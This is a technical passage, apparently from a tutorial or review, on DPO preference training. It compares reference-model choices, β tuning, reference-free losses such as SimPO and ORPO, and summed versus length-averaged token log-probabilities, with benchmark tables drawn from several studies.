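| 0.1 | 14.03 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 9.38 | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 9.96 | 77.8% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 10.46 | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 7.86 | 75.8% | 60.5% |
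| 0.005 | 12.36 | 76.6% | 70.4% | degenerate | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Both models did best at a β well below the usual 0.1, but got much worse when β was a little lower still. At 0.01, tulu-2-7b scored lower than before DPO, and at 0.005 its text degenerated. A Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters also peaked at 0.02 and degenerated at 0.001.

The exact position of the peak is less certain than the collapse below it, because the paper gives one score per setting, without error bars. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which covers training without a reference model, reports standard deviations of about one point for win rates on the same benchmark. With that much variation, 16.06 and 16.25 are effectively the same result, and the tulu-2-7b scores from 0.1 down to 0.02 are hard to tell apart. The Qwen2 scores ranged only from 4.75 to 5.89, compared with 4.82 before DPO.

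Neither reward accuracy nor ranking accuracy would have identified the best β. Reward accuracy hardly changed, and it was still 75% for the tulu-2-7b model that produced degenerate text. Ranking accuracy rose steadily as β fell, even after quality had collapsed. Theorem 4.1 would lead us to expect a rise. In the running example, lowering β to 0.01 raises the loss at which the ranking flips from 0.087 to 0.580.

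A smaller β also requires larger changes from the reference model to reach the same margin. A margin of 2 requires a gap of 20 nats between the two log-ratios at β = 0.1, 200 at 0.01, and 400 at 0.005. If training spread 200 nats evenly over two responses of 300 tokens each, each token's log-probability would change by only a third of a nat, but Liu and colleagues found that the changes are very uneven. They averaged the log-ratio of each token in the vocabulary over the validation set and found that a small share of tokens had moved much further than the rest. That share grew as β fell.

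Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token lost the most probability, and it lost more at smaller β. A token with an average log-ratio of −10 is about 22,000 times less likely than under the reference. Making the end-of-sequence token less likely leads to longer outputs, and outputs did generally get longer as β fell. The KL penalty behind DPO applies to whole sequences, so it does little to prevent an extreme change at a single token.

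### A stronger model as the reference

If using the SFT copy as the reference limits the policy, a better reference model might limit it less. Liu and colleagues kept the same two policies but took the reference log-probabilities from Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which itself scores 20.55, or from Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scores 34.40.

| Policy | Reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.005 |
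|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-7b | Mistral Instruct | 18.74 | 20.25 | 19.58 | 17.18 | 15.34 |
| mistral-7b | Llama 3 70B | 13.29 | 9.59 | 10.99 | 15.37 | 11.70 |
| tulu-2-7b | Mistral Instruct | 7.61 | 7.85 | degenerate | degenerate | degenerate |
| tulu-2-7b | Llama 3 70B | 9.79 | 11.17 | 10.31 | 9.16 | 3.29 |

They conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the policy, and suggest that compatibility comes from similar architectures or pre-training data. The results with Mistral Instruct support this well. Using it as the reference raised the score of mistral-7b, which shares its base model, from 16.25 to 20.25, but left tulu-2-7b below its starting score at every β. The results with Llama 3 are much weaker evidence. With Llama 3 as the reference, tulu-2-7b scored at best 11.17, only 0.7 points more than with its own copy as the reference, and the scores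 of mistral-7b rose and fell with β in no clear pattern.

Llama 2 and Llama 3 use different tokenisers, so their log-probabilities can't be compared token by token. Training with one as the policy and the other as the reference model still proceeded normally, because DPO needs only each model's log-probability for the whole response.

With a stronger, compatible reference, the best β rose to 1, about a hundred times the best value when the reference was a copy of mistral-7b itself. The large-β limit of the loss, max(0, Δ_ref − Δ_π), may explain why. A policy that starts as a copy of its reference already has Δ_π = Δ_ref, so training with a large β barely changes it. When the reference is a better model, the policy can learn from Δ_ref, and a large β trains it to match that margin. This is consistent with mistral-7b's score of 18.74 at β = 10.

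Even so, the best result did not exceed the reference model's own 20.55. A developer who can deploy the stronger model has little reason to train another one towards it. The method is more useful when the stronger model is too large or expensive to run for users, but the gain from Llama 3 70B was small.

### A reference updated during training

The 2024 paper *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* proposes updating the reference model from the current policy during training. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that updates can improve DPO. In *Pre-DPO* (2025), Pan, Shen and colleagues object that updates may weaken the regularisation and that frequent updates make the weights of different pairs more alike.

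When the trainer replaces the reference with the current policy, every log-ratio returns to zero, the loss returns to ln 2, and every pair again has a weight of 0.5. In the running example, a reset at Δ_π = −22 changes the offset from −24 to −22, so the ranking flips at a loss of 0.105 instead of 0.087. Later resets let it flip at a still higher loss, but β then limits only the drift since the last reset, so each reset lets the policy move further from the original reference.

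If the reference model were reset to the current policy at every step, the DPO gradient would give every pair a weight of 0.5. This is the unweighted objective under which Rafailov and colleagues saw models degenerate. The interval between updates is therefore a second regularisation setting alongside β. Anyone who updates the reference should keep the original SFT log-probabilities, because the logged rewards then measure only the change since the last update.

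### A reference already trained on the preferences

Pan and colleagues train twice on the same data. They first train the SFT model with DPO or a method that needs no reference. Then they start again from the original SFT model and train it with DPO, using the model from the first run as a frozen "guiding" reference.

In the second run, the policy and reference differ at the start, so the weight of a pair, σ(β(Δ_ref − Δ_π)), varies between pairs from the first step. At β = 0.05, a pair starts with a weight of 0.88 if the first run raised its log-probability difference by 40 nats, and 0.12 if the first run lowered it by 40 nats. The second run thus gives more weight to pairs learned in the first run. The idea is that pairs that were not learned are often too hard for the model or conflict with the rest of the data.

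On Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, the second run raised the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 by an average of 2.5 points, with gains from 1.1 to 5.0. On Arena-Hard the average gain was 2.6 points, with one small loss among eight comparisons. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain these gains. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, two ordinary passes of DPO scored 35.2, while one ordinary pass followed by a guided one scored 39.3. For the base version, the scores were 11.0 and 12.5.

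In further tests, the gains were less even. The researchers split UltraFeedback into halves and trained a guiding reference on each. On the first half, a reference trained on the same pairs raised the score from 11.6 to 13.9, but on the second half it raised the score only from 13.9 to 14.1. Liu and colleagues had already tried a DPO-trained reference on mistral-7b in 2024, which raised the score from 16.24 to 16.75 at best.

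Pan and colleagues also cite higher average weights at the end of training as a sign of better data use. This is weak support, since a reference with larger Δ_ref values raises the weights by construction. Their method also depends on what the model learned in the first run. If it memorised wrong labels, the guiding reference will give those pairs high weights too.

### Several references at once

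Multi-reference methods try to combine the strengths of several models. The natural objective penalises a weighted average of the policy's KL divergences from K references, with weights α_k that sum to 1. The optimal policy is the same as with a single reference, the normalised weighted geometric mean of the K models. The normalising constant cancels between the two responses in a preference pair, so the reference offset is the weighted average of the models' offsets, Δ_ref = Σ α_k Δ_k.

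Multi-reference preference optimization (MRPO) instead works with a lower bound on that objective, which leads to a weighted harmonic mean. If two equally weighted references give a response log-probabilities of −30 and −50 nats, the geometric mean gives −40 before normalisation, but the harmonic mean gives −49.3. The reference that assigns the response the lowest probability almost entirely determines the result. A simpler alternative, multi-DPO, computes a separate DPO loss for each reference and takes the weighted sum.

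Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained a Qwen2.5 policy of 0.5 billion parameters using seven reference models of 0.5 to 14 billion. They compared the original weighting, which gives more weight to whichever model separates a pair most sharply, with new schemes based on validation accuracy, recent batches or trial and error during training. On SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safety, ordinary DPO with a single reference beat every multi-reference method unless that reference was Phi-3 Medium, which was often confident and wrong.

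On UltraFeedback, a scheme that weights reference models by their validation accuracy did slightly better than single-reference DPO, within wide error bars. The paper ranks this scheme first on UltraFeedback in one passage but in another lists it among the methods whose training failed there with numerical errors.

Wu and Echarghaoui infer that the reference model is mainly a check on grammatical coherence and that one reference is enough. Their results support the second claim more than the first. They measured only per-token ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, and the degenerate tulu-2-7b model shows that this accuracy can look good even when the generated text is bad. They also used just 5,000 training pairs and did not fully tune β. Still, these experiments give no reason to run seven references.

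### What takes the reference's place when there is none

Deleting the reference from the DPO loss leaves

loss = −log σ( β · log π(y_w|x) − β · log π(y_l|x) ).

This is Chen and colleagues' rescaled loss at γ = 0. Liu and colleagues show that it corresponds to maximising reward plus β times the policy's entropy. The optimal policy is proportional to exp(r(x, y)/β), as if the reference gave all responses the same probability. No real language model does that, because the probability of a longer response is a product of more token probabilities below 1. If rewards are bounded and response length is not capped, the sum of exp(r/β) over all possible responses is infinite, so the objective has no optimum.

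They trained mistral-7b with this loss and with a third objective, which uses the SFT model's probability of the response without the prompt as its reference. Each row shows the result at the best β.

| Reference | Score | Ranking accuracy | Average length in tokens | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 | – |
| SFT model (DPO) | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 | 0.01 |
| none | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 | 100 |
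| SFT model without the prompt | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 | 0.01 |

The model trained without a reference had the highest ranking accuracy, but it scored lower than DPO and its answers were twice as long. Its end-of-sequence probabilities also became more extreme, but they differed less between chosen and rejected responses than DPO's did.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss needs such a large β because higher entropy prevents degeneration. A simpler reason may be that, at β = 100, a pair that the policy ranks correctly by just 0.1 nats has a weight of 0.00005, so training stops widening the gap almost as soon as the ranking is right.

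Published reference-free methods add other safeguards. The most prominent is SimPO, from Meng and colleagues, which divides each log-probability by the response's number of tokens, |y|, and requires a minimum lead γ:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ ).

This γ is a target margin, unrelated to the factor that Chen and colleagues apply to Δ_ref. In the running example, the average log-probabilities are −1.5 and −1.6 nats per token. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the argument of σ is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 and the loss is 1.17. To reach the target, the chosen response would need a lead of γ/β = 0.5 nats per token. SimPO can also be read as length-normalised DPO with a target margin and a reference that gives every token the same probability. The average log-probability under that reference is the same for both responses, so it cancels.

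Other methods add an SFT term, −λ log π(y_w|x), which directly raises the probability of the chosen response.

| Objective | Score it compares | Safeguards in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | summed log-probability | SFT term; no further push once the gap exceeds a threshold |
| CPO | summed log-probability times β | SFT term |
| RRHF | average log-probability per token | SFT term; no further push once the ranking is right |
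| ORPO | log-odds of the average token probability (geometric mean) | SFT term |
| SimPO | average log-probability per token times β | length normalisation; target margin |

SimPO also relies on conditions outside its loss to keep the policy close to where it started. Meng and colleagues credit a small learning rate, varied preference data and the robustness of large models. They measured a fairly small KL divergence, but concede that the method could in principle reach a low loss while producing degenerate text.

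A reference does not guarantee that a model keeps its abilities either. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 68.7% to 49.8% after DPO and to 50.7% after SimPO. With the four methods that include an SFT term, it stayed between 64.6% and 67.4%. Those methods also produced far smaller gains on AlpacaEval 2, so the GSM8K scores may have dropped less only because the methods changed the model less. The SFT term did not always help, as a Mistral 7B model fell from 28.1% to 4.8% after RRHF.

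### Is reference-free training better than DPO?

Meng and colleagues report that SimPO beats DPO in all four of their settings. Pan and colleagues later compared the two methods on other models. The table gives length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2. "Base" models were first trained with SFT on public data, while "Instruct" models had already been tuned by their developers.

| Study | Starting model | DPO | SimPO |
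|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B Base | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Base | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B Base | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 33.8 |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B Base | 24.8 | 34.7 |
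| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 51.7 |

Liu and colleagues reverse such claims only for ORPO. ORPO scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2, beating the 13.42 of Zephyr, which was trained with DPO at β = 0.1. Once they tuned β, DPO on the same SFT model reached 16.25. They took ORPO's score from a public leaderboard and did not train SimPO. The reference-free loss they did train lacks SimPO's length normalisation and target margin.

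Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, gave eight methods the same SFT stage and searched at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. ORPO normally combines SFT and preference training in one stage and has no β. On Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO scored 14.8 on AlpacaEval 2 in its normal form and 24.1 after a separate SFT stage, while DPO scored 23.4. In another setup, adding a β to ORPO and tuning it gained a further 3.5 points. Differences in training and tuning had put both ORPO and DPO at a disadvantage, and they explain most of the disagreement over which is better.

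The same study finds that the type of comparison matters more than whether a method uses a reference model. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO all train on the difference between the chosen and rejected scores. On Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each outperformed all four methods that push the two scores towards separate targets. Differences were small or mixed on an easy summarisation task and for a 3-billion-parameter model.

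Gorbatovski and colleagues state that, after tuning, all methods perform similarly to DPO or worse. Their Arena-Hard results on Llama 3.1 8B are slightly less favourable to DPO, which scores 19.0, compared with 20.9 for ORPO and 21.5 for SimPO, though the confidence intervals of about ±1.9 points overlap.

Unequal tuning explains less of SimPO's lead. Meng and colleagues searched more widely for their own method, trying twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO and three values of β for DPO (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). The DPO values included the best β that Liu and colleagues found for mistral-7b, but not 0.005, which Pan and colleagues found best for both of their base models. Even with 0.005 in the search, SimPO led on those models by 2.6 and 9.9 points.

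The training data is a more plausible explanation. Pan and colleagues trained their base models on the original UltraFeedback pairs, where the difference in length between the two responses averages 47% of the longer one. For the instruction-tuned models, they sampled new responses from the models, and the average difference was 30% or less. They suggest that SimPO's length normalisation helps most when lengths differ a lot. Length differences can't fully explain the results, because Meng and colleagues also used newly sampled responses for their instruction-tuned models and still found a lead of four to five points. SimPO changes three things at once, so its advantage over DPO is not evidence that removing the reference helps.

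### A procedure for choosing the reference and β

The ranges below come from models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and are starting points for a search. SimPO's β is on a different scale because it multiplies the average log-probability per token.

| Reference | Best β in these studies |
|---|---|
| frozen copy of the SFT model | 0.005 to 0.05 |
| stronger, compatible model | 1 |
| model already trained on the preferences | 0.05 to 0.2, once 1 |
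| none (SimPO) | 2 to 2.5, with γ from 0.3 to 1.6 |

1. Run SFT first, and use a frozen copy of the result as both the starting policy and the reference. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 5–10% of a set of about 208,000 conversations was enough for at least 95% of the final score. With only 1–5% of the set, DPO and IPO, which both use a reference, had an advantage.

2. Confirm that the loss starts at ln 2. Then try β at 0.1, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005, each with two or three learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. One pass over the data is a sensible start. If the best β lies at the edge of the range, extend the range.

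3. Choose β by the text the model generates. Compare length-corrected win rates, average answer length and the share of answers that run into the token limit. Reward and ranking accuracy cannot replace this step. If two values of β score within a point or two of each other, take the larger one, because smaller values lie closer to the collapse.

4. Try a stronger reference only if it shares a base model with the policy, and search β again from 0.1 to 10. The loss will no longer start at ln 2, so test the scoring code beforehand with two identical models. The stronger model's own score belongs in the comparison.

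5. If there is budget for a second run, use the first result as a guiding reference and restart from the SFT model with a larger β. Compare the outcome with two ordinary passes of DPO, which cost about the same.

6. Consider SimPO when the chosen and rejected responses differ greatly in length. It cut training time by about 20% and memory by about 10% in Meng and colleagues' test, though they note that DPO can match the memory saving by computing the reference log-probabilities separately. Tune both methods equally, and test abilities outside the preference data, such as mathematics, before and after training.

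## Summing or averaging the token log-probabilities

DPO adds up the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. SimPO, the reference-free method described above, divides the sum by the number of tokens. Applying the same division to DPO's log-ratio gives length-normalised DPO:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · [log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − (β/|y_l|) · [log π(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

A response can therefore have four scores, depending on whether the reference model's log-probabilities are subtracted and whether the token values are summed or averaged. The scores for the running example, where the chosen response has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 5, are as follows.

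| Score | Chosen | Rejected | Favours | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| policy log-probability, sum | −30 | −8 | rejected | SLiC-HF, CPO |
| policy log-probability, mean | −1.5 | −1.6 | chosen | RRHF, SimPO |
| log-ratio, sum | +4 | +2 | chosen | DPO |
| log-ratio, mean | +0.2 | +0.4 | rejected | length-normalised DPO |

Averaging reverses the ranking in both cases. It favours the chosen response without a reference and the rejected response with one. Both results are valid. As a whole, the chosen response has gained more probability relative to the reference than the rejected one, but per token it has gained a factor of only 1.22, compared with 1.49 for the rejected one. Length-normalised DPO therefore treats this pair as wrongly ordered, with a margin of −0.2, a loss of 0.798 and a gradient weight of 0.55 at β = 1.

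### How length enters each score

Two published claims about length bias can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other, because they concern different sums. Meng and colleagues write that summing the policy's log-probabilities puts long responses at a disadvantage. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO's sum of log-ratios exaggerates the reward of long chosen responses.

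Every extra token lowers a response's summed log-probability, however good the response is, but a token's log-ratio can be positive or negative. The summed log-ratio equals the mean log-ratio times the number of tokens, so for a given mean, its magnitude grows with length. If the mean is +0.02 nats, 100 tokens give +2 and 300 tokens give +6, while a mean of −0.02 gives −2 and −6 for the same lengths.

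The exaggeration that Lu and colleagues describe therefore occurs only if the chosen response's tokens have become more likely on average. If they have become less likely, as often happens in DPO, extra length lowers the response's implicit reward.

Subtracting the reference removes most of the length effect in the raw sum. In the running example, it shrinks the gap between the two responses from 22 nats to 2. Meng and colleagues measured how much of the effect remains after training by computing the rank correlation, on held-out responses, between a response's length and its average log-probability under the trained model. The correlation was 0.82 after training on raw sums, 0.59 after DPO and 0.34 after SimPO, and the SFT model's value was close to SimPO's. A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean longer answers, since their DPO model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about a fifth shorter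 than their SimPO model's.

Lu and colleagues also argue that exaggerated rewards contribute more to the gradient and so make the model verbose. But the gradient weight σ(−u) shrinks as the margin u grows. Length affects the rest of the gradient, which contains one term per token, so a 400-token response contributes four times as many terms as a 100-token response. Averaging gives both responses the same total weight, divided evenly among their tokens. In the running example, averaging therefore makes training push each rejected token down four times as hard as it pushes each chosen token up.

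### What the mean hides

A single token, such as a digit in a result or the word "not", can decide whether an answer is right. Suppose training raises the log-probability of one such token in a 500-token response by 6 nats and leaves the others unchanged. The summed log-ratio is 6, so the response has become about 400 times as likely. The mean is only 0.012, which by itself looks like almost no change. A gain of 0.012 nats at every token would give the same sum and mean, so only the individual tokens' log-ratios can distinguish the two cases.

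A larger β can compensate for the small values that averaging produces, but averaging also makes the same total change count for less in a longer response. A 6-nat gain adds 0.12 to the mean of a 50-token response and 0.012 to the mean of a 500-token response, while it adds 6 to either sum. Averaging therefore suits preferences about qualities spread over a whole text, such as tone, better than preferences about one fact in a long answer.

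Meng and colleagues justify averaging by saying that the average log-probability is roughly the quantity that guides generation. This fits beam search, which often ranks candidate texts by their average log-probability. Ordinary sampling, however, produces a response with its full probability, and the logarithm of that probability is the sum of the token log-probabilities.

A third option is to weight tokens unequally. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prompt the initial model to judge which of two responses is better. They then multiply each response token's log-ratio by the attention weight from the model's one-token answer back to that token. Tokens such as "Yes", "No", "True" and "doesn" (from "doesn't") are among the most heavily weighted. The weights average 1 within a response, so the score keeps the scale of a sum.

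On Llama 3 8B Instruct, this method had a length-controlled win rate of 60.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 49.0% for DPO, but it scored slightly below DPO on Arena-Hard. On a Llama 3 base model after SFT, it scored 1.3 points below DPO on AlpacaEval and 11.2 points above it on Arena-Hard.

### Averaging changes β

Length-normalised DPO multiplies the summed log-ratio by β/|y| instead of β. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) uses β = 5 with averaged log-ratios, which acts like a β of 0.05 in ordinary DPO for a response of 100 tokens and 0.005 for one of 1,000 tokens. At those lengths it is less strict than the usual 0.1, even though the number is fifty times as large. If the two responses in a pair differ in length, each has its own effective β. In the running example, β = 1 acts like 0.05 for the chosen response and 0.2 for the rejected one.

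Switching from the sum to the mean at the same β changes both how response length affects the loss and the effective size of β. For 300-token responses, a β of 0.1 with the mean is equivalent to a β of about 0.00033 with the sum. To reach a margin of 2, the mean log-ratios of the two responses would have to differ by 20 nats per token, which would make the model unusable. In practice, the margins stay near zero and every pair keeps a gradient weight of about 0.5. This is nearly the unweighted objective under which Rafailov and colleagues saw models degenerate. Checking the first loss does not reveal the error, because its value is the same for both forms.

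A reasonable first guess for β in the averaged loss is the β that works for the summed loss, multiplied by the typical response length. In *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to summarise Reddit posts, using summed and averaged versions of DPO and IPO with five values of β each. The best β was 0.1 for summed DPO and 3 for averaged DPO, and 0.01 for summed IPO and 0.3 for averaged IPO. They describe the averaged values as ten times the originals in the main text, but the values in their appendix differ by a factor of 30. A factor of 30 is close to what the rule predicts, since the generated summaries had average lengths of roughly 35 to 70 tokens and the β values tested were about a factor of three apart.

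Grinsztajn and colleagues also suggest that averaging could make the best β depend less on the dataset, but they did not test this. Even with averaging, β would still need tuning. For SimPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meng and colleagues raised β from about 2.5 to 10 when a stronger reward model labelled the data.

The choice between summing and averaging matters even more for IPO, because IPO sets a fixed target of 1/(2β) for the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. At β = 0.1, the target is 5 nats in total if the log-ratios are summed and 5 nats per token if they are averaged. For two responses of 100 tokens each, averaging therefore requires a total gap of 500 nats.

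According to Grinsztajn and colleagues, the paper that introduced IPO contains experiments only on bandits, which are simple choice problems without text, and does not discuss averaging. Hugging Face's TRL library does average in its IPO loss, and they cite pull request 1265, a proposed change to the library's code, as evidence. TRL therefore probably summed at first and later switched to the mean, so IPO results from different versions may not be comparable, even at the same β. To tell which form the installed version uses, one has to read its code or score a pair with known log-ratios, because the loss at the start of training is the same for both.

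### Does the derivation survive averaging?

DPO's loss follows from an objective with a KL penalty, and one can ask whether a similar objective leads to the averaged loss. The obvious candidate divides the penalty on each response by its length. It maximises the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of

r(x, y) − (β/|y|) · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

To find the optimum for one prompt, treat the probabilities π(y|x) as unknowns that must sum to 1, and let λ(x) be the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) to zero gives

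r(x, y) − (β/|y|) · ( log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + 1 ) − λ(x) = 0.

The 1 inside the brackets comes from differentiating π log π. In ordinary DPO, the factor in front is β for every response, so this 1 contributes the same amount to all rewards and cancels along with the other constants. Here it contributes β/|y|, which depends on the response. The difference between the two rewards is

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β · (mean log-ratio of y_w − mean log-ratio of y_l) + β · (1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|).

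Length-normalised DPO contains only the first term, so it is not the exact loss for this objective. The exact loss would add 1 nat to each summed log-ratio before dividing by the length. In the running example at β = 1, the first term is −0.2 and the missing term is −0.15, three quarters the size of the first. For responses of 300 and 200 tokens at β = 5, the missing term is only −0.008. The averaged loss therefore approximates the exact loss well for long responses but poorly for answers of a few words.

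The optimal policy for this objective shows what the division does:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( |y| · (r(x, y) − λ(x)) / β − 1 ).

The length now multiplies the reward. At β = 5, with λ(x) held fixed, raising a response's reward by 0.1 raises its optimal log-probability by 2 nats if it has 100 tokens and by 20 nats if it has 1,000. Dividing the penalty by length therefore lets the log-probabilities of long responses move further, up or down, so the policy still depends on length.

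If the penalty weights each token differently, as in the method of Huang and colleagues, it is no longer a function of the whole response's probability, and no exact closed form is available. Huang and colleagues instead prove a bound on the distance between the policy they derive and the true optimum. The bound grows as the weights become more uneven and the response gets longer. On their Llama 3 Instruct data, the heaviest token in a response has on average about 30 times the mean weight, and responses have around 360 tokens. With these values, the bound stays below 1 only if no token's log-ratio exceeds about 0.00002 nats. The distance can never exceed 1 anyway, so in practice the bound doesn't limit it.

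Grinsztajn and colleagues take another route that leads to the averaged loss exactly. They define an averaging operator F, which replaces the probability of each response by the geometric mean of its token probabilities and rescales the results to sum to 1:

π_F(y|x) = π(y|x)^(1/|y|) / Z_F(x).

They apply F to the reference model, find the best policy under an ordinary KL penalty towards that averaged reference, and then undo F to get back to a normal language model. The averaged version of the final policy therefore equals the averaged reference reweighted by exp(r/β). Taking logarithms gives

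r(x, y) = (β/|y|) · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels between the two responses, and no length term is left over.

The drawback is that the optimisation is over a distribution that never generates any text, since both the average reward and the KL penalty are defined on the averaged policy. A geometric mean of token probabilities does not shrink with length, so a 1,000-token response can have as much weight before rescaling as a 10-token one. Each extra token also multiplies the number of possible responses by the vocabulary size. Almost all of the averaged distribution therefore lies on the longest sequences allowed, most of them gibberish. The operator gives the averaged loss a consistent derivation, but this is a weak reason to expect better models from it.

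The paper also describes undoing F as raising each probability to the power |y| and rescaling. That is correct only when all responses have the same length, because it also raises the constant Z_F(x) to the power |y|. The loss does not depend on this step.

### Experiments on summing and averaging

Without a reference model, the evidence favours the mean. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for Mistral 7B Base and from 32.1% to 19.1% for Mistral 7B Instruct, both below ordinary DPO. Removing SimPO's target margin instead lowered the win rates by only 4.7 and 1.2 points. Without the division, the models produced long, repetitive text, though the Instruct model's answers became about a quarter longer on Arena-Hard and slightly shorter on AlpacaEval 2.

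Raw sums do so badly because of how they weight each pair's gradient. For example, suppose two responses of 300 and 200 tokens both average −1.5 nats per token, with β = 2. If the chosen response is the longer one, the argument of σ is −300 and the pair's weight is almost 1. If the chosen response is the shorter one, the argument is +300 and the weight is practically zero. Training then uses almost only the pairs in which the longer response was chosen. Consistent with this, Meng and colleagues found that a model trained without dividing by length still gave the chosen response a lower average log-probability than the rejected one when the chosen response was shorter.

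With a reference model, the case for averaging is much weaker, since the reference has already removed most of the length effect. In an appendix, Meng and colleagues tested length-normalised DPO on the same two Mistral models. Huang and colleagues removed the length factor from their token-weighted loss on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The two studies used different judge models, so scores are comparable only within a row.

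| Starting model | AlpacaEval, sum | AlpacaEval, mean | Arena-Hard, sum | Arena-Hard, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base (Meng and colleagues) | 15.1 | 21.0 | 10.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct (Meng and colleagues) | 26.8 | 21.7 | 16.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, token-weighted (Huang and colleagues) | 60.8 | 62.0 | 52.1 | 44.6 |

Meng and colleagues attribute the gain on Mistral Base to the strong length bias of the original UltraFeedback pairs, which the newly sampled pairs for the Instruct model do not have. Figures from Huang and colleagues support this description of the data. In their version of UltraFeedback, chosen responses average 269 tokens and rejected ones 235. In the newly sampled data for Llama 3 Instruct, the averages are 357 and 366.

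The first row also helps explain SimPO's lead over DPO on Mistral Base, where adding the division to DPO closes 5.9 of the 6.4 points between the two methods. On Mistral Instruct, the division widens the gap, so SimPO's advantage there must come from something else. The appendix does not state which β the normalised runs used, so it is unclear how much of either change is due to a different effective β.

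This objection applies less to the result from Huang and colleagues. They raised β from 0.005 to 2.0 when they switched from the sum to the mean, and for responses of about 360 tokens, a β of 2.0 with the mean acts like 0.0056 with the sum. The mean lowered the score on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn questions graded from 1 to 10, from 7.19 to 6.79, and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 7.5 points. They suspect that the averaged loss corresponds to maximising reward per token instead of a response's total reward.

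Answer length may be another explanation. On AlpacaEval, the raw win rate fell by 2.6 points while the length-controlled rate rose by 1.2, which would be consistent with shorter answers, and Arena-Hard does not correct for length. The experiment also covers only one model, and its loss weights tokens unequally, so it does not directly test plain DPO.

In the summarisation experiment by Grinsztajn and colleagues, the averaged versions of DPO and IPO improved more slowly at first, then reached a higher reward than the summed versions before settling at a similar level. For most of training, they had a higher reward at the same summary length. Towards the end of the second pass over the data, all methods began to exploit the reward model. The averaged versions did so more, and some summaries ended with punctuation repeated endlessly. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and scored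 the results, so the experiment does not show whether people would have preferred the averaged versions' summaries.

Prignano and colleagues used the averaged loss, or length-normalised DPO, to train Limite 1B, a one-billion-parameter mathematics model released in October 2026. They trained for one pass, in 140 updates of 128 pairs each. Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Both models wrote out their reasoning, and pairs could fill a context of up to 65,536 tokens.

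The team chose the mean so that length would not influence the reward gap. The mean also has a numerical advantage at such lengths. For two responses of 10,000 tokens, ordinary DPO at β = 0.1 reaches a margin of 2 once each chosen token has gained 0.001 nats and each rejected token has lost as much, so the pair's weight drops sharply before the model has changed noticeably. With the mean and β = 5, the same margin requires a difference of 0.4 nats per token. A summed loss with β = 0.0005 would require the same difference for this pair, but it would not adapt to pairs of other lengths.

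With a 64,000-token context, the DPO stage raised accuracy by 1.9 to 5.7 points on three competition benchmarks and lowered it by 1.5 to 4.9 points on four others. These figures measure the effect of the whole stage, so they cannot show whether averaging the token log-probabilities was better than summing them.

### Sampling tokens instead of averaging

Lu and colleagues propose SamPO, a method between summing and averaging. It randomly draws as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one has, then sums the log-ratios of the drawn tokens and of the shorter response separately. In the running example, it uses 5 of the 20 chosen tokens, whose log-ratios add up to 1 on average, and all 5 rejected tokens, which add up to 2. The expected margin at β = 0.1 is −0.1, compared with +0.2 in DPO.

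SamPO's score for a response equals its mean log-ratio times the length of the shorter response, plus sampling noise, so on average SamPO orders a pair as the mean does. Like the mean, it handles decisive tokens poorly. When a 500-token response is paired with a 50-token one, any given token of the longer response has only a one in ten chance of being sampled.

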